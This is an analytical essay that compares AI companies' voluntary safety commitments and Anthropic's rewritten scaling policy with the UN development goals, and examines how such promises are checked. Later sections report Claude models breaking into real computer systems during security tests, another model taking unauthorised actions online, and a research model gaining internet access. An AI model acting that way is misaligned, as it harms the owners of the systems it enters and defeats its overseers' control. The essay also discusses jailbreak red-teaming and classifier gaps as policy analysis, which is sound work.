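The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, and Apple came last with 13. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent, against 45 for the eight that joined in September. The first seven had only two more months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that their practices were closer to the commitments from the start. Forestier and Kim found something similar in Bhutan and Vietnam.

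Companies did best on watermarking, which means marking images and sound as made by AI. Their average was 92 per cent, but this was inflated by the half of the companies that made no models that produce images or sound. Those companies mostly got the points because they had nothing to mark. The other eight averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would presumably have done this in their advertising anyway.

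Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but their company scores work out to 17. Companies averaged 34 per cent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, although half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

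These scores measure disclosure, which is a serious limitation for security. A company may protect its weights well but keep its methods quiet to avoid helping thieves. Except under the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence. But at least one company published something for each indicator on weights, so the need for secrecy can't fully excuse the other companies' scores. The rubric was lenient in other respects. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms hinders the detection of abuse.

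Wang and colleagues recommended that, within six months of making a commitment, companies publish what they have done about it. Anthropic (2026) now keeps a public page, last updated in July, on how it is meeting its voluntary commitments. Such a page makes omissions easier to spot, although the company still decides what to include.

### Frameworks on time, reports late

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments had a deadline. Frameworks were due by the French summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. METR's comparison of company policies covers ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It includes nothing from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of Abu Dhabi or Zhipu.ai.

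The deadline clearly mattered for some of the ten. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own just before the Seoul summit, so the deadline did not prompt those three. But Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all published in the first eleven days of February 2025. It is hard to think of another reason why four competitors would finish the same kind of document within days of each other. This is about as clear as evidence gets that a commitment changed conduct, though it shows only that the companies produced the documents.

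xAI's document was a draft. The company promised a revised version within three months, missed that date and published it on 20 August 2025, more than three months late.

Companies were less punctual with reports on individual models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelling the release experimental, and published a short model card (a document describing a model's tests and limitations) on 16 April. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. OpenAI released its deep research tool three weeks before the tool's safety report, and released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card six weeks later, on the same day as its overdue framework.

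The companies could dispute that these were breaches. They committed in the White House text to report on significant new models, and in the Seoul text to be open about how they carry out their frameworks, but neither text required a report on the day of release. A report that arrives six weeks late still informs researchers, but it can't help anyone decide whether to rely on the model during those weeks. If anyone can use the model, that may also be when misuse is hardest to anticipate. Legislators in California and the EU have since made some of this reporting compulsory.

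A safety report takes little effort to write, but the tests behind it take time. If the tests aren't finished when the product is ready, the company has to either delay the launch or publish the report late. Companies did not face that choice with the framework documents, because no launch depended on them.

Graders outside the industry give companies low marks for follow-through. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours slowing down AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on their safety practices. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Meta, Zhipu.ai (by then called Z.ai) and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. The leading companies did better on sharing information than on planning how to control very powerful systems, on which no company got more than a D.

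The panel graded the companies on much more than they had promised, and experts' letter grades are partly a matter of opinion. Still, in the lower half of the table, the panel gave very similar grades to companies that had signed the Seoul commitments (xAI, Meta and Zhipu.ai) and companies that had not (DeepSeek and Alibaba). Signing made little visible difference, at least among these five companies.

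### Safeguards that cost something

Defenders of the frameworks can cite the stronger safeguards that Anthropic switched on for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as its policy had required since 2023. Anthropic began using classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations for dangerous content, to block requests for help with biological weapons. It also introduced more than a hundred security measures, including limits on how much data can leave the systems that hold the model weights. The safeguards were a continuing burden on Anthropic, because the classifiers use computing power on every conversation and sometimes block legitimate researchers.

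Two months later OpenAI did much the same. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as High in biology under its own framework. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution and had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

Both companies had written down in advance what would trigger stronger safeguards, and both acted when their tests came out badly. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic says the policy made its teams treat safety as a requirement for launch, and that competitors adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the dates are consistent with its account. The framework probably also led to earlier work on safeguards. A company that has known for a year and a half what it will need can have classifiers ready before a bad test result, instead of having to delay its product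 while it builds them.

It is less clear what the companies would have done without frameworks. A model that helped somebody make a biological weapon would be a catastrophe for its developer as well as for the victims, so a prudent company might have added filters anyway. Two competitors added them within two months, which could be explained by either the frameworks or prudence. The frameworks also did not make either company delay a product for long.

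### Eleven months without filters

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not covered part of its traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on any conversations with outside contractors from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with the new safeguards, until April 2026. Anthropic pays these contractors to converse with its models and rate their answers, and uses the ratings in training. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges without the classifiers, or some 2,700 each.

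The cause was a software setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record for a reviewer to notice. Other companies had recruited and vetted the contractors. According to Anthropic, many of these vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people who want help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

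After finding the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search every message contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own staff had produced 757 of these. All but 62 of the other 440 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers. Employees read the 62 and 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found a few conversations with possible dangerous uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

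That conclusion is plausible, but it depends heavily on the model's search. People read 92 conversations out of a very large number, and if the model overlooked a careful user who split a dangerous question into harmless-looking parts, nobody would have read that conversation. The search also came after the fact, so Anthropic could have learned from it that somebody had obtained dangerous help, but too late to prevent it.

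The gap began in the same month as the frameworks' best success and concerned the same safeguards. Anthropic had told the public that the protections were on. They were on for ordinary users, and the company evidently believed there were no exceptions. Its first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not cover the contractors' platforms and rated the relevant risk "very low". The August report changed that rating to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade".

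Anthropic's report relied on a system that its writers had not checked, much as the African ministries relied on schools' enrolment figures. But no one at Anthropic stood to gain from the missing filters as a head teacher gained from extra names on a register. The gap appears to have been an oversight, and incentives cannot explain it, except perhaps by drawing attention towards the public product. Customers, journalists and hired testers try to get past that product's filters every day and would soon notice if they were off, but none of them could see the contractors' platforms.

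Anthropic found and reported the gap itself. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose, and adds that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad. The Next Web notes that no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other developers may have no such gaps, or they may not have looked for them. Anthropic says the discovery raised its estimate of the chance that it has other, similar problems it hasn't detected.

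### Cheap, visible or already wanted

The two SDGs that governments favoured most, ending poverty and raising growth, are among the most expensive on the list, so the development record does not quite support the idea that governments keep the cheap promises. Governments chose these two because they already wanted them. Nearly every government also mentioned the goals in a policy document, which was easy to do. Keeping a promise because it is easy achieves little, whereas a government that keeps a promise because it always meant to do so may achieve a great deal, though little of that would be due to the promise.

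AI companies seem to have favoured commitments that took little effort or helped their sales. A framework document takes a few months of staff time, and most of the Seoul signatories produced one. Describing what a model can do helps to sell it, and every company that signed the White House commitments published such descriptions. The companies gave much less evidence of keeping promises that cost money without bringing in customers, such as securing model weights or paying outsiders to find flaws.

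The main exception is biological filters, which are expensive but which Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced when their frameworks required them. Health was a similar exception under the MDGs. Treating millions of people for HIV was expensive, but it happened where a fund with its own staff and money took on the job. Anthropic and OpenAI also had staff assigned to build the filters, and a written rule for when the filters had to be ready.

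A company can also keep a demanding commitment by narrowing it. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people who want to make them, and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to conclude that its models had crossed the threshold.

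Visibility probably matters more for AI than it did for development. When a government neglects its villages, the residents know, and a survey team can ask them. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether its weights are secure or its filters cover every route to the model. The low scores on weight security and the eleven-month gap are compatible both with neglect and with companies that take these duties seriously, and outsiders cannot tell which when only the company can check whether it kept its promise.

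## What happens when a target or a safeguard is out of reach?

### A missed goal becomes a later goal

When governments miss a development target, they usually adopt it again with a later date. Most of the unmet MDG targets went into the SDGs in a stricter form. After narrowly failing to halve hunger, governments promised to end it by 2030. They also promised every child a secondary education, though they had not yet got every child through primary school. Maternal mortality fell by about 2.3 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015, but the MDG required 5.4 per cent. To meet the SDG, the world would have to cut it by about 7.2 per cent a year.

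Governments could set more ambitious goals after missing earlier ones partly because they face no penalty for falling short. Each July, some of them present their voluntary reviews at a UN forum in New York, where other governments may ask questions. Nobody issues a ruling, and no country loses money or a vote for missing a goal.

The UN had enough data for its 2025 report to judge about four-fifths of the 169 SDG targets. It found 18 per cent of these on track and 17 per cent making moderate progress. Another 31 per cent were making marginal progress, 17 per cent had stalled and 18 per cent were worse off than in 2015.

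A government can also reject the goals altogether. In March 2025 an American diplomat told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the SDGs, calling them a form of soft global governance at odds with American sovereignty. The United States had never presented a voluntary review, and the goals were not legally binding, so it had no obligation to withdraw from. The goals stayed in place for other countries. The closure of USAID, the American aid agency, that July probably mattered far more, because the United States had been providing roughly 30 per cent of official aid from donor countries.

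In 2024 governments agreed to discuss what should follow the SDGs at a summit in September 2027. The summit will fall a little over three years before the 2030 deadline, about as long as governments took to negotiate the SDGs. Researchers writing in *Nature* in 2024 proposed keeping the goals and extending them to 2050. If governments do that, some of the 1990s promises on hunger and schooling will be on their third deadline.

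A safeguard tied to a capability threshold is harder to postpone than a development goal. If the model is ready before the safeguard is, the developer has to stop, break its promise or change the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### From a condition to a date

Anthropic had promised to pause if its safeguards were not ready in time, but it changed that promise. GovAI notes that, for the next level of capability, the old policy called for security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states, although Anthropic never clearly defined the whole standard. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in the next couple of years except by pausing, possibly for years.

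Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and the difference is easiest to see for AI that can automate research. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong argument that:

- even attackers backed by powerful states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe
- malicious employees with full access could not do so either
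- the model itself is unlikely to cause one.

Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is to pursue ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all important development work, assess its models' behaviour, improve its attacks on its own safeguards and publish Risk Reports. If it does all this and still cannot make the argument it recommends, the policy does not generally oblige it to stop, though there are exceptions that depend on its competitors.

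Many of these plans have dates in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function" that gets departments with other priorities to cooperate.

This part of the policy now works much more like an MDG than a capability threshold, because the safeguard is due on a set date and the capability may arrive sooner. In the October version of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its broadest security goal is due on 1 July 2027, and Anthropic aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the listed improvements by then.

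The rewrite left existing protections in place. Anthropic still promises to keep its safeguards against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before, whatever its competitors do. The change affects the safeguards it had not yet built, which were the ones most likely to force a pause.

### How Anthropic graded itself

One Roadmap goal concerns red-teaming, which means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, or ways to get forbidden answers past its classifiers. In February 2026 it set a goal that by 1 January 2027 its internal red-teaming would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all the bounty's participants combined. Anthropic would judge success in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in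 aggregate" than the bounty's. It was moderately confident of succeeding.

Like the child mortality target, the goal has a result, an indicator, a baseline and a deadline. When Anthropic (2026) updated the Roadmap in May, it kept the same aim and date, so it did not make the goal easier.

In October, Anthropic declared success almost three months early. Its *Previous goals* (2026) describes how the company built an automated system and compared it with bounties it had run between April and September. The comparison covered 24 combinations of eight forbidden questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

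That is a strong result that luck cannot explain, but the test may not have covered everything in the goal. The best submission on each question fairly measures how good the participants' attacks were, but not how many different weaknesses they found. The published comparison also covers only biological weapons classifiers. Anthropic promised a more detailed account later. Until then, readers have a summary from Anthropic, which also set the goal, ran the test and graded the results.

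The goal was also a proxy for Anthropic's larger aim of staying ahead of state-backed attackers, who may have more time, money and patience than people looking for a reward. Beating the bounty is a sensible step towards that aim, much as a borehole is a step towards safe water. The goal also did not measure whether anyone fixed the weaknesses the system found, and finding them makes the model safer only if someone does.

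The other goals that Anthropic has completed, changed or dropped had more mixed results:

| Goal | Original date in 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April | Two under way by 2 April; new goals set for each |
| List what extreme security would need, with costs and timelines | 15 May | Moved to 30 September, then "broadly achieved" |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a known set of model weights | 30 September | Built |
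| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April | Finished 29 March; no further goal set |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Declared complete on 8 July; two new goals set in October |
| Keep training in line with Claude's published principles | 1 October | Retired on 19 October, partly unmet |

Anthropic could meet its goal of starting projects simply by choosing some and beginning them, and it had been highly confident that it would. Meeting the goal did not in itself improve security. But Anthropic replaced it with more demanding goals, which is a reasonable way to handle research that nobody can plan far ahead. The UN did something similar when it moved from counting water sources to testing the water.

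Anthropic postponed one of the replacement goals about a month after setting it. It wanted the staff for its broader security work, and it had come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. Both reasons may be good, but an outsider can't tell whether a company has found a better use for its staff or is failing to deliver, and only the second would break Anthropic's promise about weakening goals. When Anthropic later declared the work broadly achieved, it acknowledged that it had not focused on the physical security controls in the original plan.

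The goal on Claude's principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution, shows how hard it can be to grade a check that finds nothing. Anthropic promised to review a sample of its training data for serious conflicts with the constitution. It ran the review, found nothing that its existing processes had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. The goal covered only conflicts "that Claude itself can detect", so the result is little evidence about subtler ones, though the review may have been unnecessary. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested its arguments about the models' behaviour less extensively than it had intended.

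One of Anthropic's current goals is almost impossible to fail. It commits the company to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal for governing the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to make one. The data retention goal had a similar provision for its next step, which Anthropic used to announce that it would set no further goal.

Most of the completed goals were for reports, proposals, prototypes and projects, so they resemble the SDG targets for means, whose link to outcomes is poorly established. But Anthropic keeps the old wording and dates on a public page, which makes its grading easier to check than many governments' reviews. Unlike the MDGs, the Roadmap has no set date for a final count, because Anthropic removes goals as it completes or retires them and adds new ones.

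### Should a company promise to stop alone?

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic wrote in February that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

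Karnofsky also expected some companies close behind the leaders to treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He thought a pause would do little to alarm governments, because there may be a long period in which a developer can't show that its model is safe and nobody else can show that it is dangerous. For example, nine months after switching on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high.

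Karnofsky also argued that staff worked hard on the safeguards for Opus 4 because they were difficult but possible, whereas protection against the most capable states seemed so remote that teams had little idea what to do next. The UN Millennium Project took nearly the opposite view and wanted planners to assume that the MDGs were feasible. Africa's experience with the MDGs offers some support for Karnofsky's argument, but it doesn't show that easier targets would have produced faster progress.

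In June, Anthropic said that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

GovAI accepts that the collective-action problem is real but has several objections. A promise to pause made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning because Anthropic would have had to sacrifice something to give it. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own without adding anything in return. GovAI also argues that if only common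 rules can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for them. It could also have made promises that would barely affect its ability to compete, such as keeping a minimum number of staff working on the Roadmap.

GovAI nevertheless came to view the new policy more favourably after studying it. It compares three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used its escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly and added more reporting. GovAI prefers the last because it considers honesty about constraints better than a promise the company would not keep. Amodei's November proposals for legislation partly answer the complaint about campaigning, though they came nine months after the rewrite.

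Other critics are harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the company promises to make a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. He concludes that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. In November the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the organisers cited the decision to drop the pause commitment, and the statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatures are better evidence of lost trust, which GovAI had also described, than of how the new policy works.

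Anthropic's argument depends heavily on how long a pause would last. If the length of tasks that leading models can manage keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow by about 30 per cent in six weeks and about a hundredfold in two years. A developer could probably catch up after a six-week pause, but probably not after two years. The argument is therefore convincing against an open-ended promise to wait for state-proof security, but much weaker against a promise to stop for a month or two while staff finish a safeguard they know how to build. Anthropic could have kept a limited promise like this when it dropped the larger one.

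### What a rival's conduct can change

A developer can also promise to stop if others do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper published by GovAI, describes a scheme in which a developer pauses certain work if its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. The developers resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

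No such scheme is in force among the leading developers. Their frameworks mostly deal with the opposite case, in which a rival carries on without protection:

| Framework | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe |
| Anthropic, 2024 to February 2026 | Could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, the same threshold without equivalent ones |
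| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Must do more than its own plan if it has a clear lead, or if all close rivals can show strong safety |
| OpenAI, 2025 | May lower its safeguards after a rival's unsafe release, but must stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | May make its adoption of safeguards depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Asks what harm its model would "uniquely" enable, so a rival's release can keep a model below the threshold |

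Meta's threshold has the exception built in, so it needs no separate escape clause. If another company has already released a model that gives the same dangerous help, Meta's model does not "uniquely enable" the harm and so does not cross the threshold. Two developers with such a rule could each point to the other's last model, and the danger to the public could grow without either crossing a threshold.

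OpenAI and Anthropic now have opposite defaults when they lack information about their rivals. OpenAI starts from full safeguards and may lower them only after confirming what its rival has done, so if it can't find out, the safeguards stay. Anthropic starts from its own plan and does more only if it has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its rivals. It acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information, and then the weaker requirement stays in place unless its leaders decide otherwise.

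Anthropic's new conditions are also hard to meet. They apply to models that cross its threshold for automated research. If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors are close and all of them can make such an argument, Anthropic must match their safety, delaying if necessary. Suppose there are four close competitors, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being able to show strong safety. All four will manage it only about 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise, at least one will fall short, which releases Anthropic from the duty even if the other three are careful.

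The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use this freedom quietly. If the company wants to proceed largely because other developers' models pose similar risks, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect its public mission. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Another clause, the reverse of the old escape clause, requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a similar cost, although it need not delay a model to do so.

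### Companies stopped anyway

In February, Karnofsky did not expect any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Within ten months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work more than once. Whether their frameworks made them pause varies by case.

The clearest link is OpenAI's pause on 7 August, when it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and the pause was consistent with that rule. But the pause covered only part of the work, and OpenAI released the model within four weeks.

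The next pauses followed accidents. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and that a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

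About a month later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. On 18 August, according to Axios, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

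Capability thresholds explain these pauses less well, because a threshold concerns what a model can do, and the incidents concerned what models had done and how well the companies had contained them. OpenAI's September pause is a borderline case, because a Critical model needs safeguards during development and a containment failure could mean those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic's policy left the decision to its leaders. In April the company had added a line saying it might pause even when none of its conditions about competitors applied.

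On 30 November Anthropic announced a pause that was not prompted by any reported accident. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's behaviour and protect its weights. Amodei described the decision as proactive. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

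The reasons Anthropic gave for the delay do not match the conditions in its policy. It did not say it was obliged to delay because it had a clear lead, or because all its close competitors had shown strong safety. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current, so it had not made the pause a rule. But the Roadmap covers much of the kind of work it paused for, and public security goals may have made it easier to justify moving so many people.

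Outside pressure is another possible explanation. The announcement came less than two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, and more than 100 people had protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The company may have acted because of its own concerns, its critics or both. As with the development goals, the announcement could fit a commitment without having been caused by it.

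These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes it impossible for a developer to stop alone. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay, although weekend rumours that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption may have affected the price. But all the pauses were planned to last weeks or ended within weeks. They show that a company will accept a short delay when its leaders see a reason for it, but not that it would have waited years for security against hostile states, which is the promise Anthropic gave up.

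A pause without a rule also has no fixed condition for ending. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". Under the old policy, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had the required safeguards before it resumed, but in January they will have to ask whether and why its leaders are satisfied.

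## Who checks the reports?

If a health ministry announces that child deaths have fallen by a third, people outside the ministry can usually check the claim. Interviewers may have asked families about their children, UN statisticians publish their own figure, and other governments can question the ministry in New York. External verification, meaning a check by someone who neither wrote the report nor gains from its result, is much better established in development than in AI. Verification in development also has gaps, and one of them grew much wider in 2025.

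### From the statistics office to the UN

Most development figures come from ministries or national statistics offices. The government pays for both, often with help from donors, and decides who sees the underlying records. In principle any newspaper or opposition party can object to a published figure, but a government can make that risky. In 2011 Argentina fined private economists for publishing inflation estimates far above the official rate. Few people had trusted the official rate since the government replaced senior staff at the statistics office in 2007. In 2018 Tanzania made it an offence to publish statistics that discredited official ones. It dropped the rule a year later, after the World Bank and others objected.

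Household surveys bypass the ministry's records. The best known are the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which USAID launched in 1984 and largely paid for. A contractor, ICF, supplied the questionnaires and training, and national agencies did most of the interviewing. Interviewers ask each woman when each of her children was born and, if the child has died, at what age. Statisticians can use several thousand such histories to calculate a child mortality rate for a country with no working death register. The questions are nearly the same everywhere, so the results are comparable across more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries. UNICEF runs a similar series, and the World Bank supports surveys of income and spending.

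Researchers who register can download the anonymised DHS answers, so Sandefur and Glassman could detect inflated vaccination figures without any ministry's cooperation. But interviewers need a government's consent to work in its country, and a government that runs its own survey can also withhold the results. In November 2019 India cancelled the release of its household spending survey, citing poor data quality. A newspaper had just reported from a leaked copy that average spending had fallen by 3.7 per cent in six years.

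UN agencies combine surveys, registers and ministries' reports into their own estimates. Member states pay for much of this work and foundations for some of the rest. For vaccination, WHO and UNICEF's rule of thumb is to keep the government's figure if a good survey comes within ten percentage points of it, and otherwise to go by the survey. If a ministry reports 92 per cent, the agencies publish 92 if the survey finds 84, but something close to 75 if it finds 75. This protects governments from corrections based on sampling error, but it also means a ministry can overstate coverage by several points for years uncorrected.

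Governments can object to the estimates but can't veto them. In 2006 the UN's Economic and Social Council told the agencies to consult countries before publishing, and they now send out drafts for comment. In May 2022 WHO estimated that India had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in the first two years of the pandemic, about ten times its official count of COVID-19 deaths. India had objected to the method for months, but WHO published the figure anyway.

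The Voluntary National Reviews are a much weaker check. Each government pays for its own review, writes it and chooses what to include. At the UN's yearly forum, each government usually gets half an hour or less to present its review and take questions, and civil-society groups may be able to ask one or two of them. Nearly every UN member has presented at least one review.

Researchers who have read the reviews find more plans than results. In 2018 Allen, Metternicht and Wiedmann examined 26 countries and found that they had made progress on the early stages of planning but had done little analysis of how pursuing one target might help or harm another. The UN's Committee for Development Policy, a panel of independent experts that regularly reads the reviews, has found that governments readily repeat the pledge to "leave no one behind" but are much less likely to name the groups at risk or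 explain how they will help them.

Civil-society groups in some countries write shadow reports to fill in what the government left out. In 2021 a Brazilian coalition judged that 92 of the 169 SDG targets were going backwards and that none was making satisfactory progress. Brazil's government had presented a review in 2017 and did not present another until 2024. Groups that write shadow reports depend on grants, volunteers and whatever data the state publishes, and they have no formal way to make the government answer. When a country reports on a UN human rights treaty, a committee of experts reads the shadow reports alongside the government's and issues written findings, but the July forum has no such committee.

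### When the surveys lost their main funder

USAID cancelled the DHS contract in February 2025, while the new American administration was dismantling the agency. Work stopped on surveys in about two dozen countries. The Gates Foundation later provided temporary funding to finish some of them and restore access to the data.

Countries typically hold such a survey every five years. If a country held one in 2020 and missed the next, it could reach the SDG deadline in 2030 with data ten years old. The UN would still publish a child mortality rate for that country, using a statistical model to extend the earlier trend. The line on the chart would look as smooth as before, but with a wider margin of error around it. If progress had stalled since 2020, perhaps because of the same aid cuts, the estimate would be slow to show it.

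USAID had been a good funder in one respect, because the ministries whose figures the surveys checked had no control over its budget. But it paid for so much of the work that one government's decision disrupted checks on dozens of others. A checker needs money that does not come from the party it checks, preferably from several sources.

### Reviewers whom the developer invites

Checking in AI starts with reports that developers write about themselves. Anthropic's experts draft its Risk Reports, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then approve them. The company promises to show the full text to at least 200 employees, and any employee can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. This check is useful because employees may notice what a report leaves out, but they work for the company and many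 own shares in it.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the public version leaves out too much. The trust can also ask for a review at any time.

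Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board, and the trust must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with dangerous-capability tests and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams that rely wholly on work from AI developers for their income and standing. Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

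These are good terms for a reviewer, but the requirement depends on Anthropic's own finding about its model. A developer that wrongly places a model below the threshold also avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake. The deadlines allow the board to consider a report before the reviewer has finished, although Anthropic says it will try to have the review finished first. A separate yearly outside review covers only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound.

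Anthropic has invited METR to review several reports without waiting for these conditions to be met. In a 2025 pilot, METR read the full and redacted drafts and asked for more evidence, and both sides revised their documents as a result. The revisions probably improved the report, but they also prevent readers from seeing which errors METR caught.

In METR's broadest exercise, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which confidential information could be made public. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

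The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could withdraw without the public learning of it at any point before it approved the use of its information. Readers therefore could not have known whether any company besides the four that finished had started and withdrawn. METR acknowledges that, because it relied on goodwill, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor central.

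### Government testers without a right of entry

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department, so neither needs developers' money. But both have depended on developers agreeing to give them access. In May 2026 the American government signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The administration then completed a framework for voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that, on the day the administration briefed companies, it would not say whether it planned to publish the framework.

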